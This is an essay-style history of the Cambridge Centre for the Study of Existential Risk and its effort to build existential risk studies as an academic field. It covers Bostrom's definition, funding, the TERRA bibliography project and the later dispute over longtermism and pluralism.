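# Existential Risk Studies: the Cambridge Centre's Attempt to Build an Academic Field

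## What existential risk is, and how a Cambridge centre took it up (2002–2016)

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or some comparably final loss. People in the field disagree about what counts as comparably final, but the usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2012 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, has tried to make the study of these dangers an academic field in its own right, which its researchers have come to call existential risk studies (ERS). Most of the individual dangers already have specialists, in fields such as physics, virology and climate science, but universities have mostly lacked anyone whose job is to compare the dangers or work out how one might set off another. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, an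 important early funder of CSER, justified a later Cambridge project on the grounds that such risks "will not emerge in isolation" and so have to be studied as a class.

It is an open question whether studying these risks together is useful. CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks*, the web page for its flagship project, offers as a "hypothesis" that collaborative work on them within one centre will produce new insights. This could turn out to be false if, for example, people who track asteroids and people who study viruses have little useful to tell each other.

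### Bostrom's definition

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), Beard and Torres date the beginning of the field to Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. (Beard is a CSER researcher, so this is partly an insider's history.) Writers and scientists had worried about extinction long before. Mary Shelley published *The Last Man* in 1826, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and Carl Sagan campaigned over nuclear winter in the 1980s. Most of this work took one threat at a time, though some, such as Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), surveyed several. Bostrom's newer step was to define the whole class of threats by its outcome.

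Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), which gives six categories. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks that, if they came about, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

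The second half of that definition does a lot of work. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds:

- Bangs, in which intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through accident or on purpose.
- Crunches, in which human life goes on but can never develop into "posthumanity", meaning beings with far greater capacities than people have now.
- Shrieks, in which some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable.
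- Whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps only a tiny fraction of what it could have had.

So a world of contented humans who stay as they are forever could count as an existential disaster, even if nobody in it died early. A world war with conventional weapons would not count, since humanity could eventually recover. Nor would a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, on Bostrom's assessment. Beard and Torres trace the values behind this ranking to total utilitarianism and to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Other researchers have since proposed rival definitions. CSER kept the idea of lost potential but dropped the reference to posthumans. Its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, told the journalist Richard Sergay in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*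 that the centre used "existential risk" to mean a threat that might wipe out humanity or "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing".

Bostrom gave four reasons for treating these threats as one subject. Humanity cannot learn to manage them by trial and error, because it could not recover from the first error. Existing institutions and human fears developed in response to disasters that people survived. Protection against extinction benefits everyone on Earth whether or not they pay for it, so markets will tend to supply too little of it. And the harm falls on all future generations as well as the present one.

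The first of these reasons makes existential risk hard to study scientifically, because the event has never happened and there are no past cases to count. Bostrom therefore treated the probabilities as degrees of belief based on the best evidence available at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure then. He also thought it "surprising how little systematic work has been done", and attributed this to the newness of the technologies, the speculative and interdisciplinary nature of the topic, and a dislike of depressing subjects.

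### Why a tiny reduction in risk can look so valuable

Much of the early interest in existential risk came from total utilitarianism, which holds that we should bring about the greatest possible sum of well-being. A happy life adds to that sum whether the person is alive today or would otherwise never exist.

An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. One rule for choosing when the results are uncertain is to pick the action with the highest expected value. By this rule, a one-in-ten chance of saving 100 people is worth the same as saving ten people for certain.

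Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. It developed after 2009 around groups such as Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded. It focused first on global poverty. Its members rank causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are.

Some of them then shifted their focus from poverty to the far future. They reasoned that if most people who will ever live have yet to be born, the best way to help many people is to help future generations. This is longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a leading moral priority. Nick Beckstead set it out at length in his doctoral thesis in philosophy.

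Sagan estimated that if humanity lasts another 10 million years on Earth, some 500 trillion people could still be born. A programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would then have an expected value of 500 trillion × 0.000001, or 500 million lives. That is 500 times the value of a programme certain to save a million people who are alive now. Someone who gives Sagan's figure only a 1% chance of being right, and counts no future lives otherwise, would still value the first programme at 5 million lives. Bostrom later ran the argument with 10^54 years of possible future life, at which point almost any reduction in risk outweighs everything else.

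The result depends heavily on who counts. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that utilitarians should favour "making people happy" but be "neutral about making happy people". That view excludes the 500 trillion and leaves about 8 billion living people. The first programme is then worth some 8,000 lives, far fewer than the second. Another worry is about the tiny probabilities. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises to create an immense amount of well-being in return for a favour. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but anyone following the rule must still comply because the promised amount is so large. Beard and Torres point out that one can therefore read Bostrom's numbers as a reason to reject the method. They also say that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing human extinction, though most give it less weight than utilitarianism does.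 One can therefore study extinction risk without being a longtermist, and after 2020 researchers in the field argued openly about whether they should.

### Founding a centre and finding the money

CSER began in the summer of 2011, when the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the team behind Skype. Price recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) that Tallinn thought the chance of dying in an AI-related accident was as high as that of dying from heart disease or cancer. Price, who held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge, introduced Tallinn to the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees had already put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at perhaps 50%. Beard and Torres credit the book with drawing attention to the subject but consider the figure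 "of little scientific or academic value".

When the University of Cambridge announced the three men's plan in November 2012, Price said openly that he wanted to use the university's standing to give these issues "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve". He worried that if serious researchers avoided the subject because it sounded like science fiction, their avoidance would add to the danger.

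At that point CSER had famous founders but no offices or long-term funding. Tallinn paid for its first activities, an existing humanities centre at Cambridge hosted it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh managed it part-time from the Future of Humanity Institute, the research group that Bostrom had set up at Oxford in 2005. CSER and the Institute applied together to the European Research Council for a five-year grant to create "A New Science of Existential Risk". The bid reached the final round but failed. In a comment under *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that reviewers had ranked it very highly but that its chances had always been slim, because the sum was large and the subject was "not a 'traditional' academic discipline". An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council also failed. This is the applicant's explanation,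 not the funders', but if it is right, CSER needed money to build a discipline while the public research councils preferred to fund disciplines that already existed.

Private donors got CSER out of difficulty. It reported the European rejection alongside news of two new sponsors. Matt Wage worked in finance and belonged to the effective altruist organisation 80,000 Hours, and Victoria Elenowitz ran an investment fund in New York. In July 2015 the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* announced a £1 million grant for AI research, to be shared by CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute. The money came from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. The first large grant for the subject as a whole started that October. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* gives the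 amount as $2,744,668 over three years, with Price as director.

Two months later the Leverhulme Trust gave Cambridge more than five times that sum, just over $15 million across ten years, according to *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). The money went to a spin-off, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which deals only with AI. CSER's own funding did not become more secure until 2019, when a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching gifts from foundations and individuals, covered its work to 2024. CSER's *Fundraising Success* described this as the end of the centre's time as a "start-up" research group.

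### Three goals

CSER sums up its work as understanding, impact and field-building. In CSER (2020), a six-monthly report, it explains these as studying existential risk, developing strategies to reduce it, and fostering a worldwide community that works on it.

The three goals call for quite different activities. Understanding means research, and the papers in that report include a mathematical model of the decline of the Western Roman Empire and an argument that causing extinction would wrong the ancestors who made sacrifices for posterity. Impact means getting officials and companies to act, for instance by talking to the Singapore government or the British defence ministry's think-tank. The report lists visiting scholars, public lectures and talks at other universities under field-building. A centre could do well at impact without establishing an academic field.

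The wording is from 2020, but CSER was already trying to build a field before then. Its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) gives growing the community as the centre's "overarching early aim", along with raising the "reputability" of the topic. That community included people from industry and government, so it was wider than a discipline. When Ó hÉigeartaigh advertised CSER's first postdoctoral posts in 2015, he hoped both to grow the field and to "embed existential risk as a crucial consideration" in every relevant discipline. These aims can conflict, because if ecologists and lawyers all took up the subject in their own departments, there would be less need for a separate field.

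### Researchers, visitors and a conference

Between September 2015 and August 2016, CSER grew from one researcher to eight. The new team included a decision theorist, a specialist in disaster law, a philosopher working on future generations, a philosopher studying the culture of science, and experts on biotechnology governance and on horizon-scanning (systematic searching for early signs of new threats). Shahar Avin was working on a way to classify global catastrophes, and an ecologist was due to join in September. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that the first grants had leaned towards philosophy and social science, and expected later ones to bring in more scientists.

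CSER also hosted short-term visitors, who that year included the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the biologist John Sulston. They gave talks or joined discussions. CSER later hosted longer visits, including four researchers in the summer of 2019, one of whom wrote a report on autonomous weapons with Avin and then got a position at Harvard.

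The first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk took place at Clare College on 12–14 December 2016. In its announcement, CRASSH (2016), the humanities centre that hosted CSER, described "rapid growth" in what Tallinn called the "xrisk ecosystem" and invited papers from graduate students and early- and mid-career researchers. Each day had its own topic: AI, damage to the Earth's natural systems, and bioengineering. Speakers were to address the same questions for every topic, covering the state of knowledge, the history of efforts to deal with the risk, and what to do next. These shared questions made comparison possible, but the programme still divided the subject by hazard. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *SRA 2016 Annual Meeting* lists a symposium on the same subject in San Diego on the last day of the Cambridge conference, which filled one morning session of the Society for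 Risk Analysis's annual meeting. CSER held a second Cambridge conference in 2018 and planned a third for April 2020, which the pandemic postponed.

### What a discipline needs, and what was missing in 2016

There is no agreed test for when a topic becomes a discipline. Established ones do tend to have six things in common, and these make a reasonable yardstick:

- Shared questions. ERS had the beginnings of these in Bostrom's definition. But a workshop that Price led in Arizona, which CSER's *Towards a New Science of Existential Risk* describes, was still asking "what sort of science" could handle the subject at all.
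- Shared methods. These were missing. CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) advertised for people to help develop "a general methodology", and in the meantime each researcher used the tools of a home discipline.
- A literature. There was plenty of relevant work, scattered across many subjects, and no common bibliography to find it with.
- Journals. The field had none of its own. CSER's decision theorists, for example, had a paper under review at *Synthese*, a philosophy journal.
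- Training. No university offered a degree in the subject. CSER hoped to become a "training ground" for future researchers, but those it hired had doctorates in something else.
- Posts. CSER had eight researchers on fixed-term grants, and without new money its funding would run out in September 2018.

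## A classification, a bibliography and a review of methods (2017–2020)

Between 2017 and 2020, CSER researchers tried to give the field the common methods and bibliography it lacked. They began with a new way to classify global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover.

### Three questions about every catastrophe

Earlier studies mostly took one event at a time, such as an asteroid impact or a pandemic, and traced how it might kill people across the world. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues instead asked three questions about every scenario: which critical system fails, how the failure spreads worldwide, and why people fail to prevent it or limit the damage.

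A system is critical if disrupting it beyond some limit would seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Avin and colleagues arranged these systems in levels, from basic physical conditions, through cells and organs, up to ecosystems and technological systems such as food supply and health care. Failures at the lowest levels kill people directly. The systems at the highest levels keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks.

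A crop failure in one region becomes a global catastrophe only if something spreads the damage. Wind, ocean currents, airports and the internet can all do this. Some threats, such as viruses and computer worms, also copy themselves. Prevention can fail because of individuals, institutions or relations between states. Avin and colleagues give the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

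A volcanic super-eruption, for example, throws out some 1,000 cubic kilometres of ash and rock. The critical system is the food supply, because dimmer sunlight could ruin harvests for several years. The atmosphere spreads the damage by carrying fine particles around the world. Nobody can stop a volcano, so the third answer concerns preparation. Governments that think only a few years ahead might never have funded ways to produce food without sunlight.

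Comparing scenarios makes the scheme more useful. Avin and colleagues sorted eight of them by critical system and means of spread, and found that asteroid impacts and nuclear war, like large volcanic eruptions, could block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Alternative foods would therefore help with three dangers with quite different causes, which is easy to miss if volcanologists, astronomers and arms-control experts each work alone. They added that a measure does not deserve priority just because it covers several risks, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter.

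Avin and colleagues left the third question out of their table because it would have split every scenario into many smaller ones. A pandemic that starts because a country neglected its veterinary checks, for example, is a different policy problem from one that starts with a laboratory leak. The omission is understandable, but it leaves the part of the scheme closest to policy the least developed. The team also hoped that researchers would discover dangers nobody had thought of by examining unexplored combinations of systems and spread mechanisms. The eight scenarios could not test this, because the team had chosen them for being familiar and plausible. A note to the 2024 reprint credits the paper with providing a framework for much of CSER's research, though this is the centre's view of its own work.

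### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Three scholars with an interest in law and policy brought in another scheme from disaster studies. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter that they first presented at CSER's 2016 conference, wrote it as a formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the event that strikes, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage, and the exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake (hazard) threatens a town only if the town stands in an earthquake zone (exposure) and its buildings can collapse (vulnerability). Because the formula multiplies the three factors, reducing any one of them reduces the risk. Liu and colleagues did not put numbers on the factors, so in practice the formula works as a checklist.

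They sorted vulnerabilities into four types:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human. People need a steady supply of food, which is why a volcanic winter could kill so many.
- Passive vulnerabilities come from omission. Liu and colleagues give the lack of a warning system for super-volcanoes as an example, along with the lack of public investment in alternative foods.
- Active vulnerabilities come from negligence in what people have built or organised. Growing the same few staple crops everywhere leaves the world's harvests open to a single engineered disease.
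- Intentional vulnerabilities are ones that somebody keeps on purpose. The United States holds nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that might be false, since this readiness strengthens deterrence.

They used the same four headings for exposure. This makes little difference for a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable, because better institutions would not save anyone from them.

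Liu and colleagues thought that researchers had concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected "boring apocalypses", in which a fragile society declines slowly or collapses after a modest shock. Their approach gives governments more options, because they can make society sturdier without knowing what will hit it. It also makes the limits of the subject much harder to set. Liu and colleagues' examples include distrust of the authorities, dependence on markets and globalised diets, and if all of these belong to the study of existential risk, it is hard to say what doesn't. The approach has lasted nonetheless, and in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the risk comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that both arise within the global system.

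### How TERRA finds papers

When CSER set out to list the field's literature, it had to decide in practice what belonged to the field. Gorm Shackelford, who worked at CSER and in Cambridge's zoology department, led the project, called The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA). *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works.

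They wanted to make systematic reviews possible. In these, researchers follow a stated procedure to try to find all the evidence on a question, rather than citing only what they already know. Medicine relies on such reviews, and conservation biologists had begun to build databases covering their whole subject. Bibliographies of existential risk already existed, but their compilers had not set out clear rules for searching and selecting.

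The team started from one of these older lists, the Global Challenges Bibliography, which ran to 2013. They searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, using the bibliography's keywords and checked whether the results included the works on the list. When the search missed a work that was in Scopus, they usually added a keyword that would find it. The final keywords include "human extinction", "existential threat", "doomsday" and "survival of human".

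Volunteers then read the title and abstract of each result and marked it relevant or irrelevant. A risk counted as catastrophic if it would cause roughly 10 million deaths or more, and as existential if it would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Unlike Bostrom's definition of existential risk, this one does not mention lost potential. To be relevant, a paper had to deal explicitly with the possibility, probability, impact or management of a catastrophic or existential risk. A paper on the chance that an asteroid will kill everybody qualified, but a paper on the geological traces of a past impact did not. Works about art, fiction or religion did not qualify either.

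Volunteers also tagged papers by type of risk. CSER lists fifteen types on TERRA's methods page and concentrates on ten. The other five are toxic pollution, changes in human behaviour, permanent totalitarian rule, hostile aliens and the shutdown of a simulated universe.

Anyone could take part, and CSER recruited through social media and a workshop at its 2018 conference. It offered co-authorship to people who assessed at least 500 publications, which helps explain why the paper has 24 authors.

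The last component was a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The team trained it on 80% of the assessed papers, using the first 200 words of each abstract and the volunteers' verdict, and kept back the other 20% to test it. The network converted each word into numbers that reflect how the word relates to the others in the abstract, and learned which patterns went with a verdict of "relevant" so that it could estimate the probability that a new paper was relevant. Each month it picked out likely papers from new search results and the team emailed them to participants, but a paper entered the main bibliography only after at least one person had assessed it.

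### How far the volunteers agreed

By 31 August 2018 the search had found 12,635 publications, and 51 people had screened 10,001 of them. At least one person judged 2,313 of these (23%) relevant. At least two people had screened 5,961 of the publications. At least one of them judged 1,722 of these relevant, but two or more agreed on only 628.

Shackelford and colleagues reported agreement of 87% across all 5,961 papers and 56% across the 1,722. The two figures are easy to reconcile. Nobody accepted the other 4,239 papers, so each of those counts as 100% agreement, and averaging them with the 1,722 at 56% gives 87%. If one of two readers says yes and the other says no, agreement on that paper is 50%. So where anybody thought a paper belonged to the field, the readers were split nearly down the middle on average. (The lower figure is a bit harsh, since it leaves out every unanimous rejection.)

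The 87% probably includes many easy rejections of papers that were clearly not about existential risk. In *Concept Mapping for CSER's "TERRA" Project*, a report for CSER (2020), the developer Stefan Haselwimmer mapped the search results so that papers with similar wording sat close together. One region held 1,050 papers, largely on cell biology and cancer, and two reviewers had accepted none of them. The keyword "survival of human" had brought in many of these papers, because medical researchers write about the survival of human cells. Haselwimmer suggested filtering out such papers before volunteers saw them.

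Agreement also varied with the type of risk. It was highest for biotechnology, at 74%. The rates for AI, climate change, natural pandemics and cosmic disasters were also significantly above the overall average of 56%, while those for ecosystem failure, geological disasters, war and the failure of technological systems did not differ significantly from it.

Shackelford and colleagues offered three possible explanations. AI and biotechnology may be closer to what people in the field think of as existential risk, in which case less distinctive risks could be neglected. AI and biotechnology may simply be bigger risks. Or the pattern may come from who volunteered, as the participants were not a random sample of researchers. The data cannot show which explanation is right, but the first fits the difficulty with Liu and colleagues' approach. A paper on superintelligent AI is usually about a catastrophe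 from the start, whereas someone reading about soil loss or power grids has to decide how bad things must get before the paper counts.

The search found more papers each year, but a shrinking share of them were relevant. Shackelford and colleagues called the growth exponential, but they fitted a quadratic curve, which rises less steeply in the long run. The relevant literature also grew, and Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) describe its growth over two decades as considerable in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*.

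### What the neural network saves and what it misses

A classifier's precision is the share of the papers it selects that are relevant, and its recall is the share of all the relevant papers that it selects. There is a trade-off between the two. If the network selects every paper with even a small chance of being relevant, it will miss very few relevant papers but also select many irrelevant ones. The team set three thresholds and applied them to the 2,758 papers that nobody had read by late August 2018.

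| Version | Recall | Precision | Papers left to read | Estimated relevant papers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium-recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low-recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

With the high-recall version, volunteers can skip 1,500 papers and lose only about 4% of the relevant ones. They save less time than this suggests, since people reject many irrelevant papers at a glance. The low-recall version leaves only 243 papers to read but misses half of the relevant ones. That may be fine for a monthly reading list, but it is unsuitable for a systematic review, which aims to find every relevant paper.

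The estimates in the last column are rough and slightly inconsistent. Shackelford and colleagues estimated that about 303 of the 2,758 papers were truly relevant. But the high-recall version was estimated to have found 305 while missing 4%, which implies a total of about 318, and the low-recall version found an estimated 122 at 50% recall, which implies only 244. The totals differ because the 303 assumes that 11% of the unread papers were relevant, the share that two or more people had accepted among papers with several readers. The other figures are based on the network's results on its test papers. If the team had used the 23% that at least one person accepted, their estimate would have been more than 600. "Truly relevant" can only mean relevant in the volunteers' opinion, and their opinions differed a great deal.

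TERRA has other limits. Scopus, the only database the team could search automatically, covers mainly journal articles and leaves out many of the books that shaped the field, including Rees's *Our Final Century*. By August 2018, 21% of the search results were still unassessed, and many others had been assessed by only one person. Shackelford and colleagues advised people to use TERRA together with older bibliographies.

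### Whether TERRA is still running

The public monthly updates appear to have stopped. The last of the 17 updates in CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* is from January 2021. Each listed between 2 and 21 papers. On the project's home page, *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, CSER still advertises monthly updates running "to today", and the 2024 reprint of Shackelford and colleagues includes a note inviting readers to sign up for them. Subscribers may have kept getting emails after the public posts ended.

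The bibliography itself continued to grow. CSER's *All publications* includes several works from 2024, including a paper on how AI might influence human evolution. Some entries seem not to meet the inclusion criteria, such as an article on Covid-19 and diabetes. The separate list of papers that the network selected and nobody has checked fits the criteria less well. It includes a study of carbon dioxide from the soil of cold coniferous forests.

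CSER acknowledges in its guidance on the tool that volunteers could be too permissive, especially at first, because they did not want to exclude anything others might find relevant. It has since clarified the criteria and removed some mistakes by hand. CSER also sees some evidence that large language models could improve both precision and recall, but thinks it may be too soon to adopt them.

### Estimating the chances

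Shackelford and colleagues imagined that TERRA might one day lead to a "Doomsday Database" of evidence on the probability and impact of every type of risk. They admitted that it was difficult to see how a list of papers could become such a database. Even a perfect list would not solve the problem that researchers arrive at their probabilities in very different ways.

In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) compared ten such methods. Some rely on judgement. The simplest is one person's opinion, such as Rees's estimate of 50% for civilisation's survival, while a survey averages the opinions of many people. Structured elicitation, which conservation biologists have done much to develop, takes experts through a set procedure designed to reduce bias. Other methods rely on data or models. Researchers can extrapolate from the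 record of past events, or draw a fault tree, which starts from a disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Beard and colleagues informally judged the methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy. They found no single best method, since each suits some purposes better than others. They were more critical of how the methods were used, because researchers in the field often kept citing figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available. If they are right, researchers could fix some of the problems with estimates of existential risk by choosing their sources more carefully, despite the lack of past extinctions to study.

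Seth Baum, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published a friendly reply, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020), which pointed out that this probability depends on how severe an event turns out to be. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a nuclear war this century, and that one such war in twenty would destroy civilisation for good. The chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is then 0.5%, so an analyst who reports only the 10% has not estimated the existential risk. The calculation is harder if a catastrophe unfolds slowly or if two happen at once.

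Baum also re-examined the ten methods and found that the easier ones to use tend to give worse results. Good estimates therefore take a lot of time and money, so Baum wanted analysts to design them to support actual decisions. A government deciding whether to store more food, for example, may not need a precise estimate of the probability of extinction, or any estimate of it.

Beard, Rowe and Fox answered in July 2020 with *Existential Risk Assessment*. They accepted a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but thought the field could easily improve on both. This is plausible if, as they had found, many researchers were using even simple methods badly. They also stressed that whether a claim about probability is appropriate depends on its context.

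Their remaining concern was that the term "existential catastrophe" can be a description or a value judgement. It is a matter of fact whether a disaster kills everyone, but whether a surviving society's losses are comparable to extinction depends partly on what one values, and no method of estimating probabilities can settle that.

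## The dispute over longtermism and pluralism (2020–2023)

After 2020, researchers in the field openly disagreed about whose values should decide what counts as an existential catastrophe. Longtermists judged a risk mainly by what it could do to the entire future. Pluralists wanted the field to accept several ethical outlooks, definitions, methods and disciplines, without making any of them its foundation.

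### Three waves

In their history, which runs to 2020, Beard and Torres sorted the research since 2002 into three "waves" and compared the definitions, values and methods of each.

The transhumanist wave began with Bostrom's definition. Its researchers wanted humanity to survive so that it could produce vast numbers of happy posthumans. They mostly studied one cause at a time and looked for a step on the way to catastrophe that they could block. Some also used the doomsday argument, in which you treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. Up to 100 billion people have been born so far. The chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two if there will be 200 billion people in total, but one in a thousand if there will be 100 trillion. On this reasoning, the smaller total, and so an earlier end for humanity, is more likely than we would otherwise think. People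 outside the field have generally been sceptical.

The longtermist wave grew out of effective altruism and was not inherently committed to transhumanism, though most of its researchers thought in roughly utilitarian terms and relied on expected value and Bayesian probability, in which people revise their degrees of belief as evidence comes in. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord gave this wave its own definition of an existential catastrophe, an "event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Beard and Torres thought longtermist effective altruists made up a large part of the field in 2020, and maybe a significant majority.

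The systemic and pluralist wave came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers ask how catastrophes arise from many interacting systems, as Avin and colleagues did, and many reject the goal of maximising future value. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, argued that extinction would be bad because it would harm the people who experience it, rather than because it would prevent future value. On that view, a disaster that kills billions is nearly as important as one that kills everybody. Kuhlemann therefore wanted more work on "unsexy" risks such as soil loss and freshwater scarcity, which build up slowly and belong to no single discipline. Definitions in this wave are looser, and many authors simply write about "human extinction" or "civilisation collapse".

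Beard and Torres warned that the waves overlap. None has replaced another, and many scholars have moved between them without noticing any great change of mind. The history is also an argument for the pluralist wave, to which both say they belong. They end their accounts of the other two waves with a list of limitations, and that of the pluralist wave with two lessons for the whole field. Torres also published the essay *Against Longtermism* in 2021.

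### The techno-utopian approach

A much more direct attack came in December 2021 from two early-career researchers, Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of CSER. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, gave the name "techno-utopian approach" to what they saw as the field's dominant way of thinking. They described three pillars:

- Transhumanism, on which a future with the most advanced technology possible could be enormously valuable, partly because posthumans would have better lives than ours.
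- Total utilitarianism, on which it would be a catastrophe if those lives never came to exist.
- Strong longtermism, on which we should, at least in some situations, choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long run, even if people alive now lose out.

They meant this as an ideal type and accepted that individual authors might hold only parts of it. To show its influence, they counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk, against 24 for Liu and colleagues' alternative. That comparison is a bit unfair, as they partly admitted, because one of Bostrom's papers came out 16 years before Liu and colleagues' paper.

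Cremer and Kemp complained that hardly anybody holds this combination of views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, so the share who are total utilitarians must be smaller. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. An unpopular view may be right, but nobody knows which moral theory is correct, so Cremer and Kemp thought it risky to let a minority view determine which dangers to study on everyone's behalf.

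Longtermists answer that many ethical views lead to the same priorities. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined someone who wants 8 billion ordinary humans to keep living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and who gives future people only 1% of the weight of present ones. If each person lives for 80 years, that future contains 10 trillion lives, which at 1% each count for as much as 100 billion people today, more than twelve times the world's population. This person would still want to put a lot of effort into preventing extinction, despite not being a transhumanist and heavily discounting the future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord also gives reasons for preventing extinction that do not depend on adding up lives, such as obligations between generations.

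Cremer and Kemp thought that such reasons show why different moral theories condemn extinction, but not why most of what matters lies in the far future. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. The longtermist reply therefore works well for extinction but much less well for other outcomes. The person in the example would be delighted with 100,000 years of happy technological stagnation, which Bostrom would count as a disaster.

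Cremer and Kemp also distrusted expected value calculations, because somebody first has to decide what is valuable, and that decision may not be visible in the final number. Longtermists reply that expected value does not assume utilitarianism. Beard and Torres explain that the argument can apply to anything one values, such as art, science or romance, since a bigger future could contain more of it. This is true, but the argument still assumes that more is better, and someone who values keeping promises need not want as many kept promises as possible.

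Critics also complained that researchers put speculative dangers such as AI ahead of climate change, for which there was far more evidence. (AI is much less speculative now than it was in 2021.) Longtermists can reasonably reply that it makes sense for a community to specialise in what others neglect. Many effective altruists chose AI because so few people were working on it, whether or not they thought it the most likely cause of catastrophe. But this is a better defence of a movement than of an academic field, because a field that claims to study all the risks together can't leave some of them to other people.

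### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp worried most that studying existential risk could make the world more dangerous. Governments often use a threat to justify emergency powers and then keep them, and if the threat is the end of humanity, they could try to justify almost anything. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it allowed the authorities to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Fear of sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch an attack that could kill tens of millions.

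Their main example was Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers technologies that would by default destroy civilisation once somebody invented them. Bostrom discusses one remedy in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that "freedom officers" could watch for dangerous behaviour and send in drones or the police.

Bostrom's defenders objected that the argument supports such measures only if technologies of this kind are likely to appear, and that Bostrom discusses at length how a despot could abuse the measures. Cremer and Kemp left out this condition in one summary of the argument. But they also pointed out that Bostrom promoted the idea in a TED talk, and that the article appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. Policymakers who read only the box may overlook the condition.

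The historical evidence for this charge is suggestive at best. Cremer and Kemp show that governments abuse emergencies, and that nuclear weapons made the United States more secretive and less democratic. They give no example of research on existential risk having this effect, so for now the charge is a warning about what could happen.

### The influence of funders

According to Cremer and Kemp, by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. They objected that much of the field depended on a few very rich donors, some of whom also sat on advisory boards.

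Cremer (2021), in a forum post also titled *Democratising Risk*, reported that the pair had lost friends, collaborators and mentors by writing the paper. They had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Some reviewers told them that the field welcomed criticism and that no techno-utopian approach existed, and then tried to prevent publication. Cremer wrote that these reviewers acted largely out of fear of offending funders, but admitted that the pair did not know whether the fear was warranted.

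Several funders replied under the post. Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, offered to fund critical work on longtermism. Another grant-maker promised that such criticism would not count against the pair or their institutions. A third person wrote that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy. One reader asked for more detail, and whether the threat of losing money was "real or imagined".

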